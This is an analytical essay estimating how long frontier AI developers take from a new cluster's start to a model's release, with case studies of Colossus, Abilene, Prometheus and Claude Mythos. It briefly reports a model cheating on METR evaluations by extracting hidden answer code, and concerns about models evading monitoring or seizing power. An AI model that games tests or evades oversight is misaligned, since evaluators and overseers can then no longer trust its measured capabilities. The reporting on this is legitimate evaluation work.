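GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. The same cluster performs 4 × 10¹⁹ useful operations per second, so it would need 5 × 10⁵ seconds for this, or just under six days. GPT-4's actual run took 90 to 100 days. In December 2025, Microsoft's larger Fairwater site in Atlanta could have done 23 runs of GPT-4's size in a month, according to *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025), a short analysis for Epoch AI.

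Developers still train for months because they use the extra speed to train larger models. A four-month run on the 100,000 H100s uses about 21 times as much compute as GPT-4's run. Mertens and colleagues found a relation between compute and test scores which implies that this increase would multiply the odds of a correct answer by about 2.8, raising a score of 50% to about 74%. A six-day run would finish nearly four months sooner but without that gain.

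A developer also can't shorten a run indefinitely by adding chips. Each update to the model depends on the one before, and only so many chips can usefully share the work of one update. The six-day figure assumes that 100,000 chips can divide a GPT-4-size run without losing efficiency, which may be optimistic.

Training runs have been getting longer as clusters have grown. Epoch AI estimates that the training time of frontier language models has increased by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.3 to 1.5. The estimate is based on 38 models, each among the five largest by compute when it was released. Longer runs have provided about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, so if runs stopped getting longer, compute would grow more slowly unless developers used more chips to compensate.

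### The longest run worth starting

A developer can also start too early. Chips and algorithms keep improving, and a training run is usually limited to those available when it begins. Epoch AI uses this trade-off to estimate the longest run that makes economic sense.

Suppose that a developer has a fixed budget and must finish at time *T*. It starts at time *S* and keeps the same chips and algorithms until the end. Chips improve at a continuous annual rate *h* and algorithms at a rate *a*, so the effective compute of the run is proportional to

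*E(S) = (T − S) × e^((h + a)S)*

The first factor is the length of the run, and the second is the quality of the technology at the start. Starting later shortens the run but improves the technology. To find the best start, differentiate with respect to *S* and set the result to zero:

*e^((h + a)S) × [(h + a)(T − S) − 1] = 0*

The exponential is never zero, so the bracket must be. The optimal length, *L = T − S*, is therefore

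*L = 1/(h + a)*

Epoch AI estimates that the computing power a dollar buys grows 1.35 times a year and that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given result threefold a year. The continuous rates are the natural logarithms of these multipliers:

*L = 1/(ln 1.35 + ln 3) = 1/(0.300 + 1.099) ≈ 0.715 years ≈ 8.6 months*

Most of the result depends on algorithms:

| What improves while the developer waits | Growth per year | Optimal length |
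|---|---|---|
| Chips only | 1.35x | 40 months |
| Algorithms only | 3x | 10.9 months |
| Both | 4.05x | 8.6 months |

The row for algorithms alone is arguably the right one for a cluster that already exists, since waiting does not improve its chips. Epoch AI includes hardware progress because a developer that buys chips now gives up the chance to buy better ones later. The 90% interval for the optimal length runs from 6.1 to 14.2 months, mainly because the pace of algorithmic progress is very uncertain, with estimates ranging from a factor of two to a factor of six per year.

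Missing the optimum costs little. Relative to the best possible result, a run of length *ℓ* achieves

*(ℓ/L) × e^(1 − ℓ/L)*

With *L* at 8.6 months, a four-month run gets about 80% of the maximum effective compute, and a twelve-month run gets about 94%. A developer could therefore choose either length, depending on whether it has any reason to hurry or to wait. The formula works better as a rough upper limit than as a prediction of what developers will choose.

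If the trend in run length continued, it would reach the optimum around May 2027, though Epoch AI's interval extends from August 2025 to September 2029. Assuming growth by a factor of 1.4 a year up to May 2027, a typical frontier run would last about seven and a half months in December 2026, longer than the three or four months analysts commonly assume. Using the longer figure would add several months to their estimates of the release lag.

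Participants in a 2023 mentorship programme between Epoch AI and a Harvard student group tested an earlier version of the model on 95 past training runs. The longest run lasted six months, which contradicted only the strictest form of the model. That form also counted growing budgets as a reason to wait, and put the limit on run length at 5.4 months.

The data gave much less support to the reasoning behind the limits. If developers chose the length of a run by weighing time against better chips, they should generally have used recent chips. Instead, the average run used a GPU that was about two and a half years old, which roughly halved its speed per dollar. Longer runs also didn't tend to use worse chips than shorter runs in the same year, except in 2016, when the data included only four runs.

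The testers also disputed two of the assumptions. Chips improve in jumps every year or two, so a developer that waits three months will often find the same chips on sale. And a company can keep using its chips after a run ends, which makes buying them late less wasteful than it is in the model. Contributors to EleutherAI, an open AI research group, told the testers that they did not plan around future hardware because progress was too hard to predict. The testers were more than 95% confident that the model did not describe how developers had chosen run lengths in the past, and 85% confident that it would remain significantly inaccurate.

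An Epoch AI researcher later replied that the argument still provided a compelling upper limit. Run lengths across notable models had been growing by about 30% a year, and recent large runs had taken up to 90 days. At that rate, runs would last nine months by the end of the decade. But the researcher agreed that other considerations matter in practice. Developers mostly weigh the improvement from further training against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late.

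The reply concedes most of the criticism and defends only the limit of about a year. The evidence on old chips probably has little relevance to today's largest clusters, since Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX have filled theirs with recent Nvidia hardware. The point about competition is more important. If competition determines how long training runs last, they could stop getting longer, or even get shorter, long before they reach nine months.

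### How post-training adds time

Much of post-training is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a set of tasks, software or another model grades the attempts, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. The updated model then tries again.

A larger cluster can run more attempts at once, but it cannot make a single long attempt much faster. If training took 1,000 rounds and the slowest attempts in each round took two hours, the attempts alone would last 2,000 hours, or 83 days, however many chips the developer had. The developer can save time by starting the next round before the slowest attempts finish, but the model then learns partly from the behaviour of its earlier versions. The developer can also cut off long attempts, but the model may then train less on the tasks that need them. If developers train models on longer and longer tasks, post-training could take up more of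 the release lag even as clusters get faster.

Lee and colleagues report goodput at Prometheus of more than 90% for Muse Wonder's reinforcement learning and more than 85% for pretraining. Reinforcement learning may do better because one failed attempt can be repeated without stopping the rest. At 90% goodput, interruptions add about 11% to the time the useful work would take, so they are unlikely to be the main reason for a long post-training stage.

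Developers seldom publish how long post-training takes. OpenAI spent six months on GPT-4 before releasing it, but that period included safety research and risk assessment, so it is only a loose upper limit on the model's post-training time. GPT-4 is also a poor guide to current models, which rely much more on reinforcement learning.

A developer can release a new version of a model by improving the same base model again, which skips the bring-up, the wait and the main pretraining run. The short intervals between versions are therefore a poor guide to how soon a new cluster will produce its first model.

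### Starting before the cluster is complete

A developer can lose many months by waiting for the last building of a large site before starting to train. Meta trained its Muse models on the completed first phase of Prometheus and is still expanding the site toward about a million GPUs.

If the developer can also add each new building to a run that has already started, the saving can be large. Take OpenAI's Abilene site, which needed thirteen months to reach an estimated 1,019,000 H100-equivalents, and suppose that a training run needs as much work as the full site can do in three months, or about 3.06 million chip-months:

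- Waiting for the full site: 13 + 3 = 16 months after the first building opens.
- Starting at once: the site takes about eight months to grow from 127,000 H100-equivalents to half its full size. It averages about 318,000 over that time, for 2.55 million chip-months. The ninth month adds about 0.56 million, which is enough to finish the run.

Starting pretraining at once would end it about seven months earlier. This best case assumes that capacity grows steadily between the known dates, that bring-up takes no time and that OpenAI uses the whole site for one run. The developer must also choose the model's size at the start, before most of the chips have arrived. If construction then slips, the model will be too large for the available computing power.

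Each new building also adds untested hardware to a run already in progress. At Prometheus's early failure rate, 8,000 new GPUs would interrupt the run every 86 seconds, so the developer would have to finish most of the bring-up before connecting them.

The network also has to reach the new buildings. Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026) describes a layer called backend aggregation, which connects thousands of GPUs across several data centers and regions. It also joins two network designs, so buildings with either design can belong to the same cluster.

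Another way to save time is to start training on an older cluster and move the latest checkpoint to the new one when it is ready. The gain is often modest, because the older cluster is usually much slower. If it runs at a quarter of the new cluster's speed, training on it during a two-month bring-up saves only half a month on the new cluster.

Moving a training run to new hardware can also delay it. If the new chips are of a different type, engineers may have to divide the model among them differently, and they have to check that training behaves the same way after the change. EleutherAI contributors claimed that OpenAI lengthened GPT-4's training by switching hardware partway through, which would mean that a move can cancel out the time it is supposed to save.

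A developer can avoid much of the trouble of moving a training run to a new cluster by moving between stages instead of in the middle of one, pretraining the model on the old cluster and doing the reinforcement learning on the new one. The new cluster's first model could then come out several months earlier than one would expect from the size of the site, because none of the pretraining happens there.

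## From a finished model to public release

After post-training, a developer still has to finish testing the model, build safeguards, find enough chips to serve it and decide who may use it. Much of this work starts before training ends. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the general public but published a report on its abilities and risks. This *System Card* (2026) describes testing snapshots of the model at various points in training. Some versions had no safeguards, which let testers see what the model could do without them.

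### Tests, safeguards and the decision

Before releasing a model, developers try to predict how it will behave once the public uses it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes how the company took recent conversations with an older model, removed identifying details and had GPT-5.5 rewrite the last reply. OpenAI then used software to label the new replies and estimate how often the model would break its rules in ordinary use. Nearly 200 early-access partners also tried GPT-5.5 on real work before release.

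Work on safeguards can take up much of the final weeks before release. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, runs alongside classifiers, smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic doubled the number of people working on cybersecurity safeguards in the month before launch by moving staff from other teams. According to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), government testers, private testers and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards.

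The company then decides whether to release the model, and to whom. Anthropic's policy requires it to publish a discussion of how a new model changes its last risk report if it releases a model significantly more capable than those in the report. Anthropic chose to withhold Mythos Preview, though the policy did not require this, because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers.

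### How long outside testers get

Some developers also give outside groups access to their models before release. These groups include METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do on their own, and the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a blog post by miclchen, collects the public dates for this testing. miclchen used an AI model for the research and spot-checked the results. The table adds release dates for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The first date comes from OpenAI, and the second uses the date of METR's report.

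| Model | First dated outside access | Release | Interval | Longest stated test by one group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | August 2022 (recruiting began) | March 2023 | about 7 months | not stated |
| GPT-4o | early March 2024 | 13 May 2024 | about 2.5 months | not stated |
| o1-preview | 3 September 2024 | 12 September 2024 | 9 days | 6 days |
| GPT-5 | 10 July 2025 | 7 August 2025 | 28 days | 3 weeks |
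| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22 September 2025 | 29 September 2025 | 7 days | under a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 4 November 2025 | 19 November 2025 | 15 days | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13 November 2025 | 24 November 2025 | 11 days | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 24 January 2026 | 5 February 2026 | 12 days | 1 week |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 April 2026 | 23 April 2026 | 21 days | 8 days |

For the six models from 2025 and 2026, the median time from first outside access to release was about two weeks. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI says at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Of the six models, only GPT-5 had an access period that long, and METR was actively testing for only three weeks of it. Many developers do not publish testing times, so the sample may not be typical.

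Two weeks can be enough to test a small upgrade, such as GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which METR judged a low-risk incremental improvement on models it had already studied. But it can be too short for a new kind of test. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because the experiments it needed would have taken too long to develop, and Anthropic released the model without one.

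More testing time does not always produce an answer. In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is how long a person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. Counting those attempts as failures gave 11.3 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR considered neither figure reliable. It also argued that testing before release cannot establish whether models are learning to evade monitoring, because finding out requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

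Outside testing seems to explain little of the delay before release, because the tests are short and developers have released models without conclusive results. Governments could change this. Anthropic has promised American agencies earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay from mid-2026, reports that the US government restricted the public release of GPT-5.6.

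### Whether the interval has shortened

The date outsiders first got access to a model shows only that the model existed by then. The end of training is a better starting point for measuring the delay before release, but developers rarely disclose it.

OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, about seven months later. Those months included post-training as well as testing.

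Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and an improved version, under the same name, in October. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, written in late January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the model's training "was conducted 9-12 months ago", or between late January and late April 2024. Based on this remark, the interval between training and release was two to five months for the June version and six to nine months for the October version.

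Amodei probably meant the June version, because he says elsewhere in the essay that Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months after GPT-4. If the range describes a run that began twelve months before the essay and ended nine months before it, the interval from the end of training to release is about two months. It is unclear from the remark whether "training" includes post-training, so this interval can't be compared directly with GPT-4's.

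Claude Opus 5 provides a firmer limit. Its knowledge cutoff, the date of the latest information in its training data, is May 2026, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) is dated 24 July, so any training that used the May data must have ended less than twelve weeks before release. The main pretraining run could have ended earlier if Anthropic added the May data at a later stage.

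Judging by Opus 5, the interval seems to have shortened for upgrades to existing lines of models. But because Opus 5 was such an upgrade, and less capable overall than Fable 5, it is weak evidence about the first model from a much larger cluster. GPT-4 is more comparable to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic describes as a larger jump in capabilities than most of its earlier releases. Anthropic staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, and Anthropic released the closely related Fable 5 to the public three and a half months later, on 9 June. If pretraining of Mythos Preview ended in early November 2025, the interval from then to Fable 5's release was as long as GPT-4's.

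The public record therefore does not show that the interval has shortened for models that are a large jump. A forecaster might reasonably allow two or three months from the end of training for an upgrade, and four to seven months from the end of pretraining for a large new model.

### Waiting for chips to serve the model

A shortage of chips may also delay a finished model's release, because serving a popular model takes capacity that grows with the number of users and that the company can't use for anything else at the same time.

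Nesov argues that a shortage of suitable chips can delay large models by many months after a new generation of hardware appears. The chips used to serve a model must hold its parameters in memory, and they work best when fast links connect all of them. A server with eight H100s has about 0.6 terabytes of memory, and a GB200 rack with 72 chips has about 14. A model with six trillion parameters, at one byte each, needs 6 terabytes. It would fill ten H100 servers, with slower connections between them, but less than half of one GB200 rack.

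By Nesov's estimate, customers can first rent a new system in the cloud six to nine months after the first deliveries. It then takes another 12 to 18 months to install enough of the system to serve a large user base. Adding the two gives

(6 to 9) + (12 to 18) = 18 to 27 months from first delivery

In late 2025 he counted 200 MW of GB200 capacity at OpenAI's Abilene site and 300 MW at Microsoft's Fairwater sites. SemiAnalysis had estimated that OpenAI needed 1.4 GW to serve its users, so the new racks could have covered at most 36% of that. He concluded that GPT-5 had to be small enough to run on older chips.

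A developer that trains a larger model on the early racks can serve it on the rest when they arrive. If training and testing take ten months from the first cloud access, Nesov's estimate implies another two to eight months before the finished model is widely released at an ordinary price.

Good engineering can partly overcome the memory limit of small servers. For example, DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, served its V3 model on groups of 320 chips spread over 40 servers. The number of users also matters. Nesov expected xAI to be able to offer a very large model before OpenAI could, because xAI had fewer people to serve.

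#### The estimate against 2026 releases

Abilene's construction roughly fits Nesov's estimate. He dates the first meaningful cloud access to GB200 racks to around spring 2025, so enough of them should have been running between spring and autumn 2026. Epoch AI estimates Abilene at 1.18 GW on 1 November 2026, about 18 to 20 months after that first access. This is at or slightly beyond the long end of his range, and later than the summer completion he had expected.

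GPT-5.5 is a less useful test because OpenAI has not disclosed its size. When OpenAI released it in April 2026, less than half of Abilene was running. It could have been a small model served on older chips or a large one served on the new racks OpenAI had by then.

The best evidence that serving capacity can restrict access comes from Fable 5. Anthropic included it in several subscription plans from 9 June but planned to remove it two weeks later, charge for its use separately, and return it to the plans when capacity was sufficient, according to MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its First Public Mythos-Class Model* (2026). Shortages therefore continued after the launch. They do not confirm the estimate of 12 to 18 months, since Anthropic relies heavily on chips from Amazon and Google, and Nesov dated the GB200 separately.

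Later prices are consistent with easing shortages. Mythos Preview cost partners $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Fable 5 launched at $10 and $50, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the current version at $8 and $40. Lower operating costs or stronger competition would also reduce prices, so the cuts don't show how much capacity Anthropic added.

A company short of chips can charge more, limit use or release a smaller model instead of waiting. Anthropic released Opus 5, which is cheaper to run than Fable 5 and better at many tasks, six weeks after Fable 5. Serving capacity may therefore affect who can use a model, and how much they can use it, more than it affects the release date.

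Regional launch dates also show little sign of shortages of computing power. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examined 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026. Of the 68 cases in which a model reached the EU or UK late or not at all, the paper tentatively attributes 56 mainly to regulation and nine to other causes, such as a lack of computing power, missing language support or an unfinished product. But this comparison would not reveal a shortage that delayed a model everywhere at once.

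### Choosing an end date for Claude Mythos

Companies often release a model in stages, and the order varies. For example, a model may go to paying subscribers first and later to the API, which lets other companies build on it. Claude 3 Opus became available through the API in Europe and the United States at the same time, but the web app opened in Europe 71 days later than in the United States. Using the date one channel opened as the release date, such as whichever opened first to paying customers, resolves most of these cases.

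Claude Mythos is harder to date because Anthropic restricted access by type of user and changed the model between stages. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, calls Mythos Preview the first model since GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, that its developer initially kept from the public entirely. Anthropic's own dates give this sequence:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since internal use began |
|---|---|---|
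| 24 February | Staff begin using an early version | 0 |
| 7 April | Selected partners get Mythos Preview | 42 |
| 9 June | The public gets Fable 5, and partners get Mythos 5 | 105 |
| 12 June | Anthropic suspends both after a US government order | 108 |
| 26 June | The government approves Mythos 5 for some US organizations | 122 |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide | 127 |

Anthropic held a 24-hour review of the early version before using it widely within the company, because it feared that the model might damage its systems. The April release went to the partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for finding flaws in important software. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* names launch partners such as Apple, Google and Microsoft and mentions more than 40 other organizations. On Amazon's cloud service, only organizations on an approved list could use the model, according to AWS's *Amazon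 Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026).

The best end date for measuring the release lag is 9 June, when the public could first use a model of this class. Using 7 April instead would shorten the lag by nine weeks. The June suspension cut off every user for almost three weeks, but it should not change the end date because it began after the release.

Even the 9 June date depends on treating Fable 5 as a successor to Mythos Preview rather than a separate model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the June release describes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as two forms of "a new large language model". Anthropic's product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, instead calls Mythos 5 the latest update to Mythos Preview. If the June models came from the same pretraining run as Mythos Preview, the public received that run's results on 9 June, but if Anthropic pretrained a new model,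 Mythos Preview has no public release date.

The delay also depends on which ability a forecaster cares about. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same parameters, but when Fable 5's safeguards detect a cybersecurity request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Fable 5 therefore performed about as well as Opus 4.8 in cybersecurity tests. The new coding abilities became public on 9 June, but the new offensive cybersecurity abilities were still not public in November, when only vetted organizations could use Mythos 5.2.

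It isn't clear how much of the wait came from safety concerns. Anthropic said it restricted the April release because of the danger of cyberattacks. But in June it still lacked the capacity to keep Fable 5 in ordinary subscriptions, so it probably could not have served a similar model to everyone in April. The safety work and the wait for chips may have run at the same time, in which case removing only one would have saved little time.

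### Internal use or public release

For some forecasts, the date of internal use matters more than the date of public release. *Beware delaying public deployment* makes this case about risks from AI that helps build its successors. Once employees can use a capable model, it can speed up research on the next one, even if the public has never heard of it. Its goals may also shape those of the successor. According to the essay, it would probably be too late to intervene by the time a model able to seize power was released to the public.

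Anyone forecasting the automation of AI research should therefore count the effects of Mythos Preview from 24 February, not 9 June. The capability gap between internal and public models could also grow even if the delay stayed the same. If AI progressed twice as fast, a three-month delay would put internal models about twice as far ahead of public ones.

The main difficulty is that outsiders usually learn about internal use only if the developer tells them. OpenAI has disclosed that employees used an unfinished version of GPT-5.5, but the model's system card gives no starting date. Even the date for Mythos Preview refers to an early version, and Anthropic may have improved the model considerably before partners received it in April. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* calls for more public evidence about internal AI development and proposes working with developers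 to produce it.

Public release is the better date for forecasts of economic effects or widespread misuse, because those depend on how many people have access. It also matters for AI research outside the company, because other developers can then use the model in their research or train their models on its outputs. The essay describes the resulting speedup in AI progress as plausibly the greatest drawback of public release, but its guess is that the benefits, including better public understanding of AI and less power in the hands of a few companies, outweigh it.

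The essay says it would be better if companies released any model nearly or fully capable of automating AI research before using it for their own research. If a company did so, the model would begin to influence the company's research on its public release date.

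## Measured delays for clusters with a known model

Epoch AI has dated the start of four large clusters that companies connect to particular models: Colossus 1, Abilene, Prometheus and Colossus 2. The median delay between a cluster's start and the release of the first model plausibly linked to it is about 200 days. The median rises to about 350 days when only models that probably had their largest training run on the cluster are counted. Choosing the right model is the hardest part of the measurement, because developers rarely explain which stages of training took place on the new chips.

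For these four clusters, the delay starts on the first date for which Epoch AI reports any computing capacity at the site. It ends when paying customers could first use the model.

### Older clusters without a clear start date

Companies used to reveal a cluster only when its first model was nearly ready, or even later, so for older cases the time from announcement to release is at best a minimum for the lag. On 19 May 2020 Microsoft announced a supercomputer with 10,000 GPUs that it had built for OpenAI. Nine days later OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3, which it had trained on a Microsoft cluster, probably this one. OpenAI opened the model to selected customers on 11 June. The 23 days from announcement to access don't measure the release lag, because training had finished before the announcement.

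GPT-4 was released at least 285 days after its training cluster came online. OpenAI finished pretraining in August 2022 after a run of 90 to 100 days, so its cluster of A100s, the Nvidia generation before the H100, must have been running by 2 June 2022. The model came out on 14 March 2023. If OpenAI switched hardware partway through, as EleutherAI contributors claimed, the 285-day minimum applies only to the cluster where the run began.

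Meta described two clusters of about 24,000 H100s each in March 2024 and released the first Llama 3 models on 18 April. Converge Digest's *AI Infrastructure Summit* (2025), a summary of a talk by Meta vice president Yee Jiun Song, indicates that Meta had a cluster of that size by 2023. If it was running by the end of that year, the lag was at least 109 days for the first Llama 3 models and at least 205 days for the largest, which has 405 billion parameters and came out on 23 July. The largest model is the better test because it needed 16,384 of the chips at once.

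### Colossus 1 and Grok 3

On 2 September 2024 Musk announced that xAI had brought Colossus 1 online with 100,000 H100s over the weekend. *Elon Musk's just fired up Colossus* (Hetzner, 2024) reported that xAI would use it to train Grok 3. The previous model, Grok 2, had needed about 15,000 H100s. xAI released Grok 3 on 17 February 2025, 168 days after the announcement.

Part of the cluster was running earlier. Musk had said on 22 July that training had begun there, and Epoch AI counts 25,000 chips by 11 August. The July start was probably small. Lockwood notes that the site had only 8 MW of power that month, while the local utility expected the full cluster to need up to 150 MW, or 1.5 kilowatts per chip. Unless xAI was already using generators, it could run

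8,000 kW ÷ 1.5 kW per chip ≈ 5,300 chips

The choice of start date changes the lag by up to six weeks, even before counting the later expansion:

| Clock starts | Chips running | Lag to Grok 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 22 July 2024, when Musk said training had begun | about 5,300, if limited to 8 MW | 210 days |
| 11 August 2024, Epoch AI's first date | 25,000 | 190 days |
| 2 September 2024, Musk's announcement | 100,000 | 168 days |
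| 17 February 2025, Epoch AI's date for the expansion | 200,000 | 0 days |

The date of 11 August best fits the definition of a first operational date and allows a fair comparison with other sites that opened in phases, so the comparisons below use a delay of 190 days.

xAI was quick by any of these dates. According to Lockwood, NVIDIA says that training began 19 days after the first rack arrived. He also mentions a rumour that xAI did not design the cluster's four 25,000-GPU halls to run as a single system. If the rumour is true, Grok 3's largest run may have used only part of the cluster, which would have made bring-up much easier.

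In July 2024, Musk said that xAI hoped to release Grok 3 by December. The model came out 7 to 11 weeks late, depending on whether he meant the end or the beginning of the month.

The next model, Grok 4, took less time. xAI trained it on Colossus with about 200,000 GPUs, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *马斯克：Grok 4.6训练进入最后阶段，2万亿参数模型下周完成初步训练* (2026). xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, less than five months after Epoch AI's date for the expansion. By then xAI had nearly a year of experience with the site, so Grok 4 is a poor guide to the delay for a new cluster.

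### Meta's H100 cluster and Llama 4

In October 2024 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors that the company was training Llama 4 on a cluster of more than 100,000 H100s. Converge Digest gives the size as 129,000. To make room, Meta emptied five neighbouring data centers and moved their work elsewhere. It also dug trenches for new fibre and quadrupled the network's capacity. Looking for new construction in satellite images would have given little warning of this cluster, because the buildings already existed.

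Converge Digest's summary dates the cluster to 2023, which is hard to believe because Meta was still using 16,384 chips for its largest Llama 3 model in 2024. The talk described the new cluster as the largest in the world at its launch. That fits late 2024 better, when Colossus 1 had 100,000 chips and had not yet doubled in size.

Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, on 5 April 2025, at least 157 days after the cluster began running. The figure is a minimum because Meta was already training on the cluster when Zuckerberg made his remark on 30 October 2024.

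On the same day, Meta presented Llama 4 Behemoth, a much larger model that was still in training and that it never released. TBPN Digest's *SemiAnalysis on Meta's Project Prometheus* (2025) summarizes a July 2025 interview in which Jeremie Ontiveros of SemiAnalysis discussed why Behemoth had run into trouble. Meta had designed it to benefit from a very large pretraining run, he said, but progress had shifted to reinforcement learning and extra computation during use, which the design suited poorly.

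Any list of release lags is biased because it leaves out models that have no release date, such as Behemoth. If Behemoth was the model that justified building the cluster, the list omits the cluster's most important project and includes only the smaller models. A forecaster who averages the lags of released models will therefore underestimate the typical wait.

### Prometheus and the Muse models

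Epoch AI's table from mid-2026 lists Prometheus as running 92,000 H100-equivalents from 14 October 2025 and about 410,000 from 18 January 2026. Epoch later reduced its figures for the following summer, so the early entries may also change. In February 2026, Meta still described the cluster as incomplete.

The lag could be measured to the release of either of two models. Meta launched Muse Spark in April 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Future of Meta Superintelligence*. It released Muse Wonder on 12 October and made it available to outside developers the same day, according to Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026). The lag is 169 to 198 days for Muse Spark, depending on the launch day in April, and 363 days for Muse Wonder.

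Lee and colleagues credit Prometheus with making the whole Muse family possible, but their figures for interruptions during training concern Muse Wonder. There is also a technical reason to doubt that Meta pretrained Muse Spark mainly on the new cluster. At the early rate of one interruption every 192 GPU-hours, with five minutes lost each time and 20% of training time to spare, the largest practical run is

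192 × 0.2 ÷ (5/60) ≈ 460 GPUs

If Meta's 99% reduction over the following year came at a constant monthly percentage, the rate would be a tenth of its original level after six months, in mid-April 2026. The largest practical run would then use about 4,600 GPUs, equivalent to about 11,500 H100s, which is fewer than Meta had used for Llama 3 two years earlier. Muse Spark was out by the end of that month, so its pretraining would have had to happen earlier, when the cluster was even less reliable.

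Meta may have fixed the worst problems in the first few weeks, which would allow a larger run sooner. Training several copies of the model in parallel also makes each interruption less disruptive. Still, Meta probably pretrained Muse Spark largely on its older H100s. Muse Wonder is more likely to be the first model that depended on Prometheus, and Meta calls it "the next step on our scaling ladder". A company that trains progressively larger models will release one soon after a cluster opens, but the model that needs most of the cluster can take much longer.

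### What OpenAI trained at Abilene

The first building at Abilene began running on 26 September 2025 with 127,000 H100-equivalents, and the second doubled the total on 24 December. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to paying subscribers on 23 April 2026, as Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* reported. That was 209 days after the first building began running and 120 days after the second, and the site was still unfinished.

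OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 at Abilene on Nvidia's GB200 systems, according to its *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026). Nvidia says the model came from the 100,000-GPU cluster that the two companies brought up together. At 2.5 H100-equivalents per GPU, that cluster is equivalent to about 250,000 H100s, which matches the capacity of two buildings at Abilene. The full cluster was therefore probably not available until late December.

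Nesov argues that OpenAI did only the reinforcement learning for GPT-5.5 at Abilene. He cites SemiAnalysis, which made that claim two days after the model's release, and a remark in March 2026 by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company was training at Abilene what he hoped would be the best model in the world. *GPT-6*, a web page that collects statements about OpenAI's models, dates the remark to 12 March and assumes that Altman meant GPT-6, but Nesov thinks he meant GPT-5.5. That model was then six weeks from release, when one would expect it to be in reinforcement learning.

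Nesov also argues from hardware. He believes a model as large as GPT-5.5 needs GB200 racks for efficient reinforcement learning, whereas OpenAI could have pretrained it on older H100s. This part of the case is weaker because he infers the model's size mainly from its price, which was twice that of GPT-5.4.

The dates fit Nesov's account well. Outside testers had access to GPT-5.5 by 2 April, 99 days after the second building opened. OpenAI would have had to pretrain the model and do most of the reinforcement learning in that time. NVIDIA also says the cluster completed several large training runs, which would leave even less time for each. OpenAI could have started in the first building in September, but with half as many chips and while still debugging a new generation of hardware. It also had alternatives, since Epoch AI lists it as a user of several Microsoft sites, including one at Goodyear,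 Arizona, that had about 210,000 H100-equivalents from September 2025.

But a short pretraining run on so many chips could still be very large. At 40% utilization, 60 days on 250,000 H100-equivalents give

2.5 × 10⁵ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 5.2 × 10⁶ ≈ 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP

or about 26 times the compute of GPT-4. A press report of 24 March 2026 also had OpenAI finishing the model's pretraining only recently, at a time when Abilene had been running for months. Nesov thinks that the report was misleading. If it was right, OpenAI had little more than a week for post-training before outside testers received the model.

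OpenAI's statement is compatible with both accounts, since a company can fairly say that it trained a model at a site where it ran only the reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning alone seems more likely, given how little time there was, but OpenAI has not said which account is correct.

#### GPT-6 Astra

If OpenAI pretrained GPT-5.5 elsewhere, its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, may be a better end point for measuring Abilene's delay. OpenAI released Astra to a limited set of organizations on 3 September 2026 and promised access to paying subscribers within days. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI described the training run as its largest and said it used more than 100,000 GPUs at the Stargate site in Texas. OpenAI has other Stargate projects in Texas, but Epoch AI lists no running capacity at any of them before 2027, so the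 site must be Abilene.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also put the number at roughly 100,000 or more and said the hardware was Grace Blackwell, the family that includes the GB200. Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* quotes him as adding that 400,000 GPUs were coming online next. The eight buildings at Abilene should hold about that many in total, so he may have meant the completed site.

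In PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, calls Astra's training run the company's first on more than 100,000 GPUs, so no run for GPT-5.5 can have been that large. Two buildings at Abilene hold about 102,000 GPUs, just enough for Astra's run. OpenAI could therefore have started it at any time after late December, without waiting for the next two buildings.

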